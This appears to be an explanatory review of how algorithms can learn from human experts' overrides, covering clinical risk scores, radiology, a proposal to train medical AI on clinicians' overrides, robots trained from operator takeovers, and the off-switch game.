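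The researchers describe the score as arguably more accurate than the doctors. Much of this difference comes from the threshold. The doctors admitted more people than the guideline recommends, presumably because they considered a missed emergency much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. A rule that admitted about as many patients as the doctors did was no more accurate than they were. But the doctors had other information besides the nine facts, so they should have done clearly better. They probably used the nine facts less well than the score does, which cancelled out much of the benefit of the extra information.

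### Finding the cases where an expert helps

Two patients almost never have identical X-rays, so the paired test doesn't work for images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extend the idea to patients whom a chosen set of algorithms can't usefully distinguish. They group patients so that, within each group, each algorithm's predictions have at most a negligible relationship with the outcome. If an expert's opinion is still related to the outcome within a group, it contains information that those algorithms don't capture.

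The researchers prove that using the expert's opinion in such a group gives a lower average squared error than any algorithm in the set. The reduction is at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², minus a small allowance for the groups being imperfect. The covariance measures how closely the opinion (Ŷ) and the outcome (Y) vary together.

Suppose the algorithms cannot distinguish between 100 patients, 50 of whom are ill. The best an algorithm can do is predict 50% for everyone, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A doctor labels 50 patients as ill and is right about 40 of them, so 10 of the other 50 are ill. Predicting 80% for the patients she labels ill and 20% for the rest lowers the error to 0.16. The covariance between her labels and illness is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15, and the reduction in error, 0.09, equals 4 × 0.15².

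The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But among the 148 patients (29.6%) whom all eight algorithms labelled as ill, the radiologists' opinions were more closely related to the correct answer than any algorithm's. Results were similar for two of the four other conditions the researchers examined.

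The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients were ill and 42 were healthy. We can use these counts to work out what would have happened if a radiologist had been free to overrule the algorithms.

| Who decides | Healthy patients correctly cleared | Ill patients missed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight algorithms | 0 of 42 | 0 of 106 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 of 42 | 17 of 106 | 41 |
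| Radiologist 2 | 20 of 42 | 29 of 106 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 of 42 | 7 of 106 | 41 |

Even in the group where the radiologists' opinions were most useful, giving them the final say would barely have reduced mistakes, and with radiologist 2 it would have increased them. Radiologist 1 would have overruled the algorithms for 35 patients and been wrong about 17 of them. Naive learning from these overrides would treat all 35 patients as healthy.

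Her opinion is still informative. Of the patients she labelled ill, 79% were ill, compared with 49% of those she labelled healthy. A hospital shouldn't send the second group home, but it could use her opinion to decide who gets a more detailed scan first. An expert can therefore have useful information without making better decisions, and may even make worse ones. In such cases a system should learn how the expert's opinion relates to patients' outcomes instead of copying her.

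The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-rays, so they added skill at reading images, which a better algorithm might also acquire. They may have agreed with the five other radiologists partly because they had similar training and habits.

The gain from an expert's opinion can also be small. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the patients with bleeding and sorted them into seven groups that simple algorithms couldn't divide further. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups, but adding those decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital might do better to ask for a doctor's opinion only in the groups where it helps most.

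The radiology experiment with 227 participants gives another estimate of how much an expert's opinion adds to an AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues scored accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The AI alone scored 0.85. A formula that combined its prediction with the opinion a radiologist had given before seeing it scored 0.88. Radiologists who tried to combine the two themselves gained no accuracy on average. A hospital can build such a formula only if it records the radiologist's opinion before showing her the prediction, because her final diagnosis mixes her information with the AI's and includes any mistakes she made in combining them.

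## A proposal to train medical AI on clinicians' overrides

To combine a doctor's opinion with an algorithm's prediction, as in the radiology experiment, a hospital needs to know which patients turned out to be ill. Hospitals often don't know this, but they can record every override. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh and colleagues make the most explicit case for training medical AI on those records. They work for the company Altitude and say their proposal grew out of running such a system in a live clinical service. They report no data from it, only that tests of some of their predictions are under way.

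The proposal concerns long-term illnesses such as heart failure and diabetes. The researchers roughly estimate that a clinician with 200 such patients responds to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so 50 clinicians would produce at least 500,000 records in six months. Collecting that many requires software that captures every response. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), a study of an AI system built into a hospital's electronic records, relied on voluntary ratings, and only 1.6% of users gave any.

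### Five types of override

Singh and colleagues sort overrides by cause, because each cause calls for a different change to the system.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the override should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something that the patient's record lacks | The facts the system collects about patients |
| Judgement | She has the same facts and disagrees | The scores the system gives to treatments |
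| Workflow | She agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing |
| Protocol | A clinic rule requires something else | The system's information about the clinic's rules |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation | The system's estimate of her capability |

When the system learns which treatment is better, it gives full weight to judgement overrides, less to capability overrides, and none to workflow overrides. If a clinician lacks confidence, the system can include guidance with its next recommendation. For a heart-failure drug, it might confirm that the patient's kidney function and potassium are in the safe range, then give a starting dose and a date for the next blood test.

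A separate model has to estimate the type of each override. If a doctor keeps the drug but halves the dose, she probably knows or believes something about this patient. If she refers the patient to a cardiologist instead, she may lack confidence or be following a clinic rule. The model also uses her past overrides, any reason she gives and what her colleagues do. But comparing her with colleagues is risky. If 85% of the most capable clinicians accept a recommendation that she rejects, the model will treat lack of skill as a likely cause, when she may have rejected it because her patient, unlike theirs, admitted to not taking his tablets.

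*Actionable Feedback* (2026) makes a similar distinction for clinicians' edits to AI-written summaries of hospital stays. It separates edits that the available information supports from edits it doesn't support, and improvements that apply generally from personal preferences. A model trained on unsupported edits could learn to invent details. The edits were partly artificial, so the study can't show how often busy clinicians make each kind.

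### How the system learns from choices

The proposal builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning choices into scores. Each action has a score, R, and the chance that someone chooses action a′ over the recommendation r depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(a′ over r) = σ(R(a′) − R(r)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training infers the scores from clinicians' choices. If clinicians choose a referral over a drug 70% of the time, the model learns scores that put the referral 0.85 ahead.

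Singh and colleagues let the scores depend on the patient's condition, s, and the clinic's payment contract, c. They also add a weight for the clinician's capability, κ, which runs from 0 to 1 and can differ between areas of medicine:

P(a′ over r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)]), where β(κ) = β0 + β1κ

Every clinician gets the basic weight β0, and β1 sets how much capability adds to it. With β0 = 1 and β1 = 4, for example, a clinician with κ = 0.2 has a weight of 1.8 and one with κ = 0.9 has a weight of 4.6. If one action leads by 0.5, the first clinician chooses it 71% of the time and the second 91%.

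The system doesn't initially know the scores or the clinicians' capabilities, so it alternates between estimating each. It holds the scores fixed and rates each clinician by how well the scores predict her choices. Then it holds the ratings fixed and re-estimates the scores, giving more weight to the clinicians it rated as capable. It repeats these two steps as new records arrive.

Singh and colleagues believe they are the first to separate people's competence from their preferences when learning a reward, but *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula for paid online workers and cites a version from 2020 and a related model from 2013. The five types, the payment contract and the use of changed recommendations are more likely to be new. A doctor who changes a recommended dose from 10 mg to 5 mg shows that she prefers 5 mg, that the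 recommendation was nearly right, and that it should have been lower.

The proposal includes the payment contract because a clinic paid for each visit earns money from referrals, while one paid for results, such as controlling a patient's blood pressure within a year, gains from prompt treatment. Singh and colleagues want to train the system on overrides from clinics paid for results. They warn that a system trained at other clinics would learn habits that suit the clinic's finances. However, in their formula a treatment's value can depend on the contract, so the system could give two identical patients different advice because their clinics are paid differently.

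### Why a good treatment might disappear

The capability weights are meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*, in which a system stops recommending a correct but difficult treatment because most clinicians are unsure how to give it. In their example, starting a heart-failure drug in primary care is better than referring the patient to a cardiologist, but 35 of 50 clinicians lack the skill to start it and override the recommendation. A naive learner counts 35 choices against the drug and 15 for it, so it stops recommending the drug.

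The researchers put the capability of the 35 at about 0.2. Suppose that of the other 15 is 0.9. If the system took a simple weighted vote, the drug would survive when

15 × (β0 + 0.9β1) > 35 × (β0 + 0.2β1)

This simplifies to 6.5β1 > 20β0, so β1 must be more than about 3.1 times β0. Each of the 15 would then outweigh two and a third of the 35.

The vote simplifies the paper's loss function, the formula that training optimises. That formula uses the weight twice, once inside σ and once to multiply each record's contribution. This effectively squares the weight when the system compares actions, so the system still favours the drug if β1 is more than about 0.9 times β0. The paper suggests no values for β0 and β1.

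The result also depends on the size of the difference in capability. If the 35 had a capability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the drug would lose the simple vote whatever the value of β1, because 35 × 0.4 is more than 15 × 0.9. For the drug to win under the paper's formula, β1 would have to be about 1.8 times β0, twice the ratio needed before.

The formula has a more basic problem. The weight β(κ) is always positive, which implies that even the least capable clinician chooses the better action more than half the time. In this model, a lack of skill makes her choices more random but can't make her usually choose the worse action. Yet suppression bias arises because unskilled clinicians usually choose the worse action. In one of the researchers' illustrations, nurse practitioners early in their careers override the drug recommendation 80% of the time. If the system had only those nurses' choices,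 the formula would have to rate the referral as better.

A better formula might include a separate term for reluctance to do something difficult. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier model with a similar term for each judge's bias towards one group of items. The system would still have to work out how much of the 80% came from reluctance and how much from sound judgement. Sorting the overrides by type is supposed to help, but then whether the system keeps recommending the drug depends on a model that guesses clinicians' reasons.

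### When the majority decides who is skilled

The weighted vote takes each clinician's capability as given, but the system has to estimate it from the same overrides. Suppose the system starts from the majority view that referral is better. It then rates the 35 clinicians who refer as capable, because they agree with that view, and the 15 who start the drug as incapable. The table shows the total weight of each group in the simple vote, with β0 = 1 and β1 = 4.

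| How the system sets capability | Weight of the 35 who refer | Weight of the 15 who start the drug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and gives everyone a weight of 1 | 35 | 15 | Drug withdrawn |
| Knows the true values (0.2 and 0.9) | 63 | 69 | Drug kept |
| Judges it by agreement with the majority (0.9 and 0.2) | 161 | 27 | Drug withdrawn |

The capability weights turn a majority of about two to one against the drug into one of six to one. Repeating the two steps doesn't help, because the new scores favour referral even more and the 35 still agree with them.

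A new system could easily start this way. For the first four to eight weeks, it takes its recommendations from medical guidelines but counts all overrides equally, so the first scores it learns will tend to reflect the majority. Its initial ratings of clinicians' capability are based on credentials, experience and specialty, and are meant as rough guesses to be replaced quickly. Those criteria are doubtful guides. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, experience didn't predict judges' skill, and even several years of outcomes gave imprecise estimates of each judge's skill. Clinicians who accept almost every recommendation add to the problem, because the system initially counts their acceptances as informed support for its existing recommendations.

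Singh and colleagues give another example, in which experienced doctors override the system's recommendation of a drug 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. They conclude that the drug is right in about 85% of the cases where the system recommends it. This follows only if the experienced doctors are right. The same pattern would appear if the drug were often unnecessary and experienced doctors had got used to prescribing it.

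A system can sometimes identify a reliable minority without seeing any outcomes. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on labels from several people while estimating how reliable each person is. In some of the simulations, one person gives the right label 90% of the time and two others only 10%. Across all the simulations, the method beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons, by 5 percentage points on average. Reliable people are easiest to identify when the others' mistakes are spread randomly over several wrong answers, because the reliable labels then form the clearest pattern. But the 35 clinicians all make the same choice, so the system would treat their labels as reliable.

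Shejole and colleagues tested their method on about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. Estimating each worker's reliability raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%. The advantage became substantial when the researchers added simulated bad workers, up to 44% of the total. In the drug example, by comparison, 70% of the clinicians are mistaken.

We can't always tell from choices alone who is reliable, even in principle. In Shejole and colleagues' formula, a worker's reliability can be negative, meaning the worker tends to choose the worse option. If we reverse the sign of every score and every worker's reliability, the formula predicts the same choices. The system therefore needs an outside assumption, such as that most people choose the better option more often than not. That assumption is usually sensible, but it is false when most clinicians are afraid to give the better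 treatment.

The ratings could also harm the clinicians. Singh and colleagues suggest dividing capability into the ability to carry out a treatment and "alignment", a tendency to put patients' interests ahead of the clinic's finances. A doctor who could start the drug but refers her patients would score low on alignment, even if she had a good medical reason. Her supervisors could see the 

score, because the researchers want capability ratings shown to them on a dashboard. She could improve her rating by accepting more recommendations, but that would make her record less informative.

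Singh and colleagues suspect that chatbot training already suffers from suppression bias. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared experts' and paid online workers' judgments of the same pairs of chatbot answers, and found that the two groups preferred opposite answers in about 9% of pairs. The choice of judges therefore changes the training data, but this result doesn't show that the experts were right or that the online workers rejected answers because they were difficult.

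### Checking the system against patients' outcomes

Singh and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. They write that without an outside check, the system could learn "clinician collective bias rather than patient benefit". They therefore leave patients' outcomes out of the training and use them afterwards to test the system. If the actions it prefers are associated with worse outcomes, its developers reject it and start again with firmer assumptions about which clinicians are capable.

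This test is useful only if it compares similar patients. Suppose the drug lowers every patient's chance of going into hospital by 5 percentage points, and the clinic sends its sickest patients to its most skilled clinicians, as supervisors at the Allegheny hotline sometimes did with complex cases.

| | Hesitant clinicians, who refer | Skilled clinicians, who start the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill patients who go into hospital | 12 of 80 (15%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
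| Severely ill patients who go into hospital | 9 of 20 (45%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All patients who go into hospital | 21 of 100 (21%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

The drug helps both groups of patients, but the referrals seem to work better overall. A system that had wrongly stopped recommending the drug would therefore pass a simple check of outcomes.

The researchers list several statistical methods for this problem. One uses the recorded facts to estimate each patient's chance of getting the drug, then compares treated and untreated patients with similar chances. Others handle illness that changes over time, where earlier treatment affects the patient's condition and therefore the next treatment. In the example, either approach could find the drug's benefit if the records showed how ill each patient was.

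These methods generally can't adjust for facts missing from the records. Context overrides are by definition based on such facts, so the check is least reliable for the overrides where clinicians know most. Singh and colleagues warn that developers without expertise in causal inference would train their systems on a "confidently biased" signal, but leave the methods to others.

A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. A clinic could show clinicians the recommendation for a random selection of patients, as the Colorado county did with its risk scores, and later compare those patients' health with that of the others. It could also add the safety checks and dosing advice to the recommendation for a random half of the hesitant clinicians. This help should lead more of them to start the drug if they lacked confidence, but make much less difference if they disagreed with the recommendation.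 This comparison would test whether the system had identified capability overrides correctly, which can't be determined from the system's own ratings.

Outcomes may also be missing from the records because patients change insurers or go to hospitals outside the network. Deaths and hospital stays usually appear, but a slow decline at home often doesn't, even though preventing such declines is a main aim of the treatment.

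The check is much easier when software can calculate the right answer. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns experts' corrections to tables of trial data into small programs. When the system has enough corrected values, it withholds 30% of them and accepts only programs that get at least 90% of the withheld values and at least 90% of the rest right. The researchers simulated the experts' corrections by supplying correct answers, so they didn't test what happens when experts are wrong. A clinic has no comparable way to find out immediately whether a patient should have had a drug.

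Singh and colleagues also recognise that the most skilled clinicians may share a mistake, for example because they trained in the same region. Giving their choices extra weight makes the system adopt the mistake faster than if all clinicians' choices counted equally. The same applies to prejudice. If highly rated doctors override a recommendation more often for minority patients, the system may learn to recommend worse care for those patients. The proposal includes no safeguard against this, and the researchers say it needs one before large-scale use.

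### When the system stops making a recommendation

A system that withdraws a correct recommendation stops collecting the evidence that could show its mistake. If the software no longer suggests the heart-failure drug, clinicians have nothing to accept or override. Skilled doctors may still prescribe it, but a system that learns only from responses to its recommendations won't use those cases.

Singh and colleagues describe an organisation that has trained its clinicians to send few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override most recommendations to refer, so the system makes fewer of them. Some patients who need a cardiologist don't see one, and their heart failure worsens. Their records show the decline but don't connect it to the missing recommendation. Overrides become rarer and the capability ratings stabilise, so a manager who relied on those figures would think the system was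 improving.

The researchers recommend comparing the system with medical guidelines, monitoring which recommendations it has stopped making, and occasionally showing some of those again. Showing them again is similar to showing a few silenced drug alerts at random, but it may work slowly. Suppose 1,000 patients a month could take the heart-failure drug, and the system shows the old recommendation for 50 of them, chosen at random. If clinicians respond as before, they will override it for about 35 patients and start the drug for about 15. If the drug lowers the risk of going into hospital by 5 percentage points, it will keep, on average, fewer than one of those 15 patients out of hospital.

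The overrides would again run more than two to one against the drug, so a system that counted them would withdraw it again. A better system would compare the health of all the patients whose clinicians saw the recommendation with that of the patients whose clinicians didn't. Random selection makes this comparison fair even if the hesitant clinicians always refer. But a clinic would need very many patients to detect such a small effect, so it should probably rely on existing drug trials rather than try to rediscover the benefit from its own records.

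### Learning from experts only where they agree

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose a more selective way to learn from human decisions. Their system learns from experts' decisions when those are consistent and from recorded outcomes otherwise, without rating anyone's capability.

The researchers mainly worry that recorded outcomes leave out some of what experts care about. Suppose nearly every worker at a child-abuse hotline investigates when a caller reports a certain kind of danger, but courts seldom remove the children from home. A model trained only on removals would rate these children as low-risk. The new method labels them as high-risk because the workers agree. For another kind of report, which some workers investigate and others close, it bases the label on what later happened to the child.

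Usually only one expert decides each case, so the researchers can't count votes. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded facts. For each case, they estimate how much the prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more in training. If the prediction is confident, depends on many experts and has little opposition from any of them, the method treats the experts as consistent. If the prediction depends mainly on one person's decisions, the method uses the outcome instead.

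De-Arteaga and colleagues report that their method predicted better than models trained on outcomes alone or expert decisions alone, both in medical simulations and with child-welfare data. The simulations are the clearer test, because nobody has a perfect measure of which children were in danger.

The method can learn a broader aim from experts, but it can't learn much from their private information. Suppose workers investigate only one of two families with identical records because of something they heard on the phone. The records can't predict that decision, so the method uses the outcome instead. The paired test for outside knowledge checks for such differences, so an institution may need it to find out what its experts know, even if it uses De-Arteaga and colleagues' method to learn what they value.

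In the drug example, 35 clinicians refer and 15 start the drug. Because they disagree, the method would learn from patients' outcomes, which would avoid the circularity of the capability ratings. But it would still have to account for skilled clinicians treating sicker patients, because a model trained on outcomes can also mistake the effects of severe illness for those of a drug.

The method fails when the experts share a bias. If all 50 clinicians were afraid to start the drug, the method would treat their agreement as expertise and learn to refer every patient. Outcomes can sometimes reveal a shared mistake, but the method ignores them wherever the experts agree. If every hotline worker closed a certain kind of report, for example, the method would learn that those children were safe, even if courts later removed many of them from their homes.

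If every judge in a bail court detained a certain kind of defendant, the method would learn that detention is right. The court would have no released defendants of that kind, and so no outcomes that could expose a shared bias towards detention.

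## Robots corrected by a human operator: where learning from overrides works

The best evidence that a machine can learn from overrides comes from robots practising tasks such as putting a memory card into a computer, while an operator watches and takes control when something goes wrong. A camera shows within seconds whether the card is in its slot, and the robot can try again, so these robots don't have the bail courts' problem of missing outcomes.

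In this setting, the recommendation is the robot's next movement, and the robot carries it out unless the operator stops it. She accepts by doing nothing, so an acceptance may mean that she approved or that she looked away.

### How a robot learns from takeovers

The simplest way to teach a robot is to record people steering it through a task and train it to imitate them. The result is a policy, a rule that turns camera images into movements. But demonstrations mostly go well, so the training data hardly cover the positions a robot reaches after a mistake. If it slightly tilts a card it is holding, its next mistake is likely to be bigger. Luo, Dong and colleagues explain in *RLIF* (2023) that errors can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the number of steps can quadruple them.

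DAgger, a method from 2011, collects data where the robot goes wrong. The robot follows its own policy, an expert gives the right movement for each position it reached, and the robot trains on the old and new data together. Errors then grow only in proportion to the task's length. People find it awkward to label movements this way, so in HG-DAgger, a 2018 version, the operator takes control instead. When the card tilts, she steers the robot until the card is straight and then lets go. The system adds the tilted positions and her movements to the training data, retrains the policy, and starts another round.

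### Copying the correction or avoiding the takeover

HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the operator's movements, so it depends on those movements being good. RLIF instead learns from the operator's decision to take over. It gives the robot's last movement before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other movement a reward of 0. It then uses reinforcement learning, which trains the robot to collect as much reward as possible over time. The only way to do so is to avoid situations that make the operator step in.

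The RLIF paper gives the example of a safety driver in a self-driving car who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A system that copies her learns to brake hard, while RLIF teaches the car not to get so close to a collision. For this to work, the driver only has to notice that something is wrong, which is often easier than driving well.

The tests were simulations in which a program played the operator. The program was bad at the task, but it used a separate, often better estimate to judge when its next movement would improve on the robot's. In the table, a score of 100 equals a reference expert's performance.

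| Simulated task | Operator's own score | Copying the corrections (HG-DAgger) | RLIF, well-timed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

Robots trained with well-timed takeovers became far better than the operators who corrected them, but those trained with random takeovers did much worse. Performance also fell when the researchers made the operator's judgement less accurate. RLIF can therefore learn from an operator who steers badly, without the capability ratings proposed for clinicians, as long as the timing of the takeovers is related to the robot's mistakes.

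RLIF also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. After 20 minutes of training, the arm succeeded every time at fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time.

### Memory cards, shelves and car dashboards

Some of the same researchers later built HIL-SERL, a system that learns from both corrections and outcomes (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*). An operator first spends about five minutes collecting images of finished and unfinished work to train a program to recognise success. She then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. After that, the robot practises, earning a reward only when the program recognises success, and she takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or into trouble.

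Half the data in each training step come from the operator's demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from everything recorded during practice. The system therefore trains on her corrections often, but it rates them like any other movement, by whether and how quickly they lead to success.

The researchers compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, giving both the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of takeovers. These are five of the tasks, with 100 test attempts each.

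| Task | Training time | Success, copying corrections | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, copying | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
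| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every test attempt on all 12 tasks, against an average of 49.7% for imitation. That average includes two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, where the imitating robot had only demonstrations to copy. On the other ten, copying corrections averaged 54%. (A robot with 100 successes in 100 attempts could still fail up to about 3% of the time.)

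In another comparison, the researchers replaced the corrections with 200 demonstrations, and the success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and zero for the dashboard. The corrections therefore helped more than a large number of extra demonstrations, at least on these two tasks. They also took fairly little human time. An operator had to supervise the training, but she needed to take over less and less, and by the end hardly at all.

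### Espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies a related method to longer household and factory tasks. The robot runs on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. People label each attempt as a success or failure. A second model learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, and the system marks a movement as positive if it lowers this estimate by enough. The robot trains on all the movements with their marks, and then produces movements like those marked positive.

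The system marks the robot's own movements according to their results, but it always marks the operator's corrections as positive. Treating whatever the operator did as right is half of naive learning.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Successes per hour, compared with training on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a double espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
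| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Assembling and labelling boxes | 1,200 | 720 | Doubled |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | Rose by half |

The robot failed about half as often as before on espresso and varied laundry, and it once made espresso for 13 hours straight. The paper reports attempts rather than hours of human work, but if each ran to the 200-second limit for an espresso, 429 corrected attempts would take about 24 hours of supervised robot time.

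These results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence that corrections help than the HIL-SERL experiments are, because the researchers didn't test the same tasks without corrections. The robot improved at folding T-shirts without any corrections. In another test, it learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, it did so without intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for that experiment.

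Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over to correct the robot disrupts the task, and that operators can't guarantee consistent quality or easily teach the robot to be faster. Once the robot folded T-shirts almost as quickly as the expert, it became hard to correct at all.

### Clumsy corrections

Treating every correction as right is risky when the robot is hard to steer. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses this rule for humanoid robots in shops, but *ROVE* (2026), a study from the company XPENG Robotics and three universities, shows how it can fail. The operators in *ROVE* controlled a humanoid with their own bodies through motion capture, without any sense of touch. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hands back just after taking over. A robot that copied their corrections with HG-DAgger became hesitant too, and did worse than one trained only on demonstrations.

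ROVE counts the clumsy period after the operator takes over as part of the robot's failure and treats only the later recovery as a possible example for the robot to imitate. It also gives more weight to the best recoveries than to average ones. Over three rounds of practice, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

Clumsy corrections also occur with simpler robots. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks, and compared each correction with what the robot had been about to do. The person's movement was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections. But people tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, so their timing, which RLIF relies on, was informative even when their steering was little better than the robot's.

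A system can also learn from part of a correction. *BEE* (2026) measures how consistently people correct each direction of movement. If operators always shift the gripper left by the same amount but lower it at varying speeds, the leftward shift is a better guide than the lowering speed. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), an AI model proposes simple reasons for a takeover, such as that the robot should keep a cup upright, and the system checks them against the recorded takeovers. Such a reason can help in situations nobody has corrected before, but it is still a guess.

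### Why these records are unusually good

The HIL-SERL robots had three advantages over the algorithms in courts and clinics. The result of an attempt appeared in seconds, so the system could check whether a correction helped. The operator's aim was simple and matched the robot's, and most of the relevant information was visible. An operator who straightens a tilted card is probably not responding to private information, fear of blame or a payment contract.

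The third advantage is that a robot can repeat a movement many times from the same starting point, which a doctor can't do when treating a patient. If the robot learns the wrong thing from one takeover, it will probably fail when it tries the movement again, and that failure becomes new training data.

The records still don't show how the robot's attempt would have ended without the takeover. Suppose the robot tilts the card, and the operator straightens and inserts it. If the system credits the success to every movement in the attempt, it learns that tilting the card is fine. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system that avoids this by not crediting the robot's earlier movements with a success that came after a takeover. Luo and colleagues similarly warn against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, because they make HIL-SERL overestimate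 how well things are going.

Rescues also distort measures of performance. During HG-DAgger training, the recorded success rate probably overstated the robot's ability because operators rescued so many attempts. The number of takeovers isn't reliable either, since fewer takeovers could mean that the robot has improved or that the operator has stopped paying attention. The best measure is the robot's success rate over a series of attempts without human help.

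### Late, early and unnecessary takeovers

People need time to react, so the movement just before a takeover may not be the one that caused the problem. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes an earlier method that also treats the moments shortly before a takeover as bad. RLIF can handle some delay without doing this, because reinforcement learning also lowers the value of earlier movements that usually lead to a takeover. But RLIF needs enough attempts to learn which movements those are.

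Distraction is harder to handle. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models an operator as taking over only when the robot's accumulated error passes a threshold, which is higher when the operator is distracted. A distracted operator may ignore everything except a critical error, so the absence of a takeover is weak evidence that the robot did well.

Early takeovers prevent damage and can produce cleaner comparisons. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees a preview of the robot's planned motion and can step in before the robot carries it out. The system then forms a true preference pair from the rejected plan and what she did from the same position. But nobody sees whether the rejected plan would have failed. If she is too cautious, the data won't show which rejected plans would have worked, just as a bail court's records don't show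 how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

Unnecessary takeovers can also slow learning by leaving the robot too little practice. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that letting a robot explore within safe limits often worked better than guiding it frequently. Under the paper's rules, an operator generally lets a badly off-course attempt run out of time, and demonstrates the whole task only after five failures in a row.

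*MILE* (2025) instead models how people decide whether to intervene, and learns from when they don't as well as when they do. *UniIntervene++* (2026) hands most of these decisions to a software agent and keeps a person as backup. This could make the timing of interventions more consistent, but fewer overrides would then reflect a person's judgement.

### What a veto reveals

How much a machine should learn from an override depends on how often the person is wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either permit the action or switch the robot off.

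Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person can tell which case it is and never errs, she permits the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or doing nothing, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

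Now suppose she makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This is better than doing nothing until e reaches 6/14, or about 43%. The error rate also determines how much her decision reveals. After a veto, the probability that the action was bad is

0.4 × (1 − e) / [0.4 × (1 − e) + 0.6 × e]

| Person's error rate | Value of waiting | Chance the action was bad, after a veto | Chance the action was bad, after permission |
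|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 73% | 14% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 50% | 31% |
| 50% | −1 | 40% | 40% |

A robot that learns naively treats everyone as if they belonged in the first row. In the third row, asking the person is still slightly worthwhile, but her veto leaves the robot with even odds. At 50%, the robot can learn nothing from her decisions.

Repeated vetoes can make up for a high error rate. If a person with a 40% error rate vetoes the same action five times, and her errors are independent, the chance that the action is bad rises to about 84%. But if the errors have a common cause, such as the lack of confidence that made 35 clinicians avoid a heart-failure drug in the earlier example, the extra vetoes add much less evidence.

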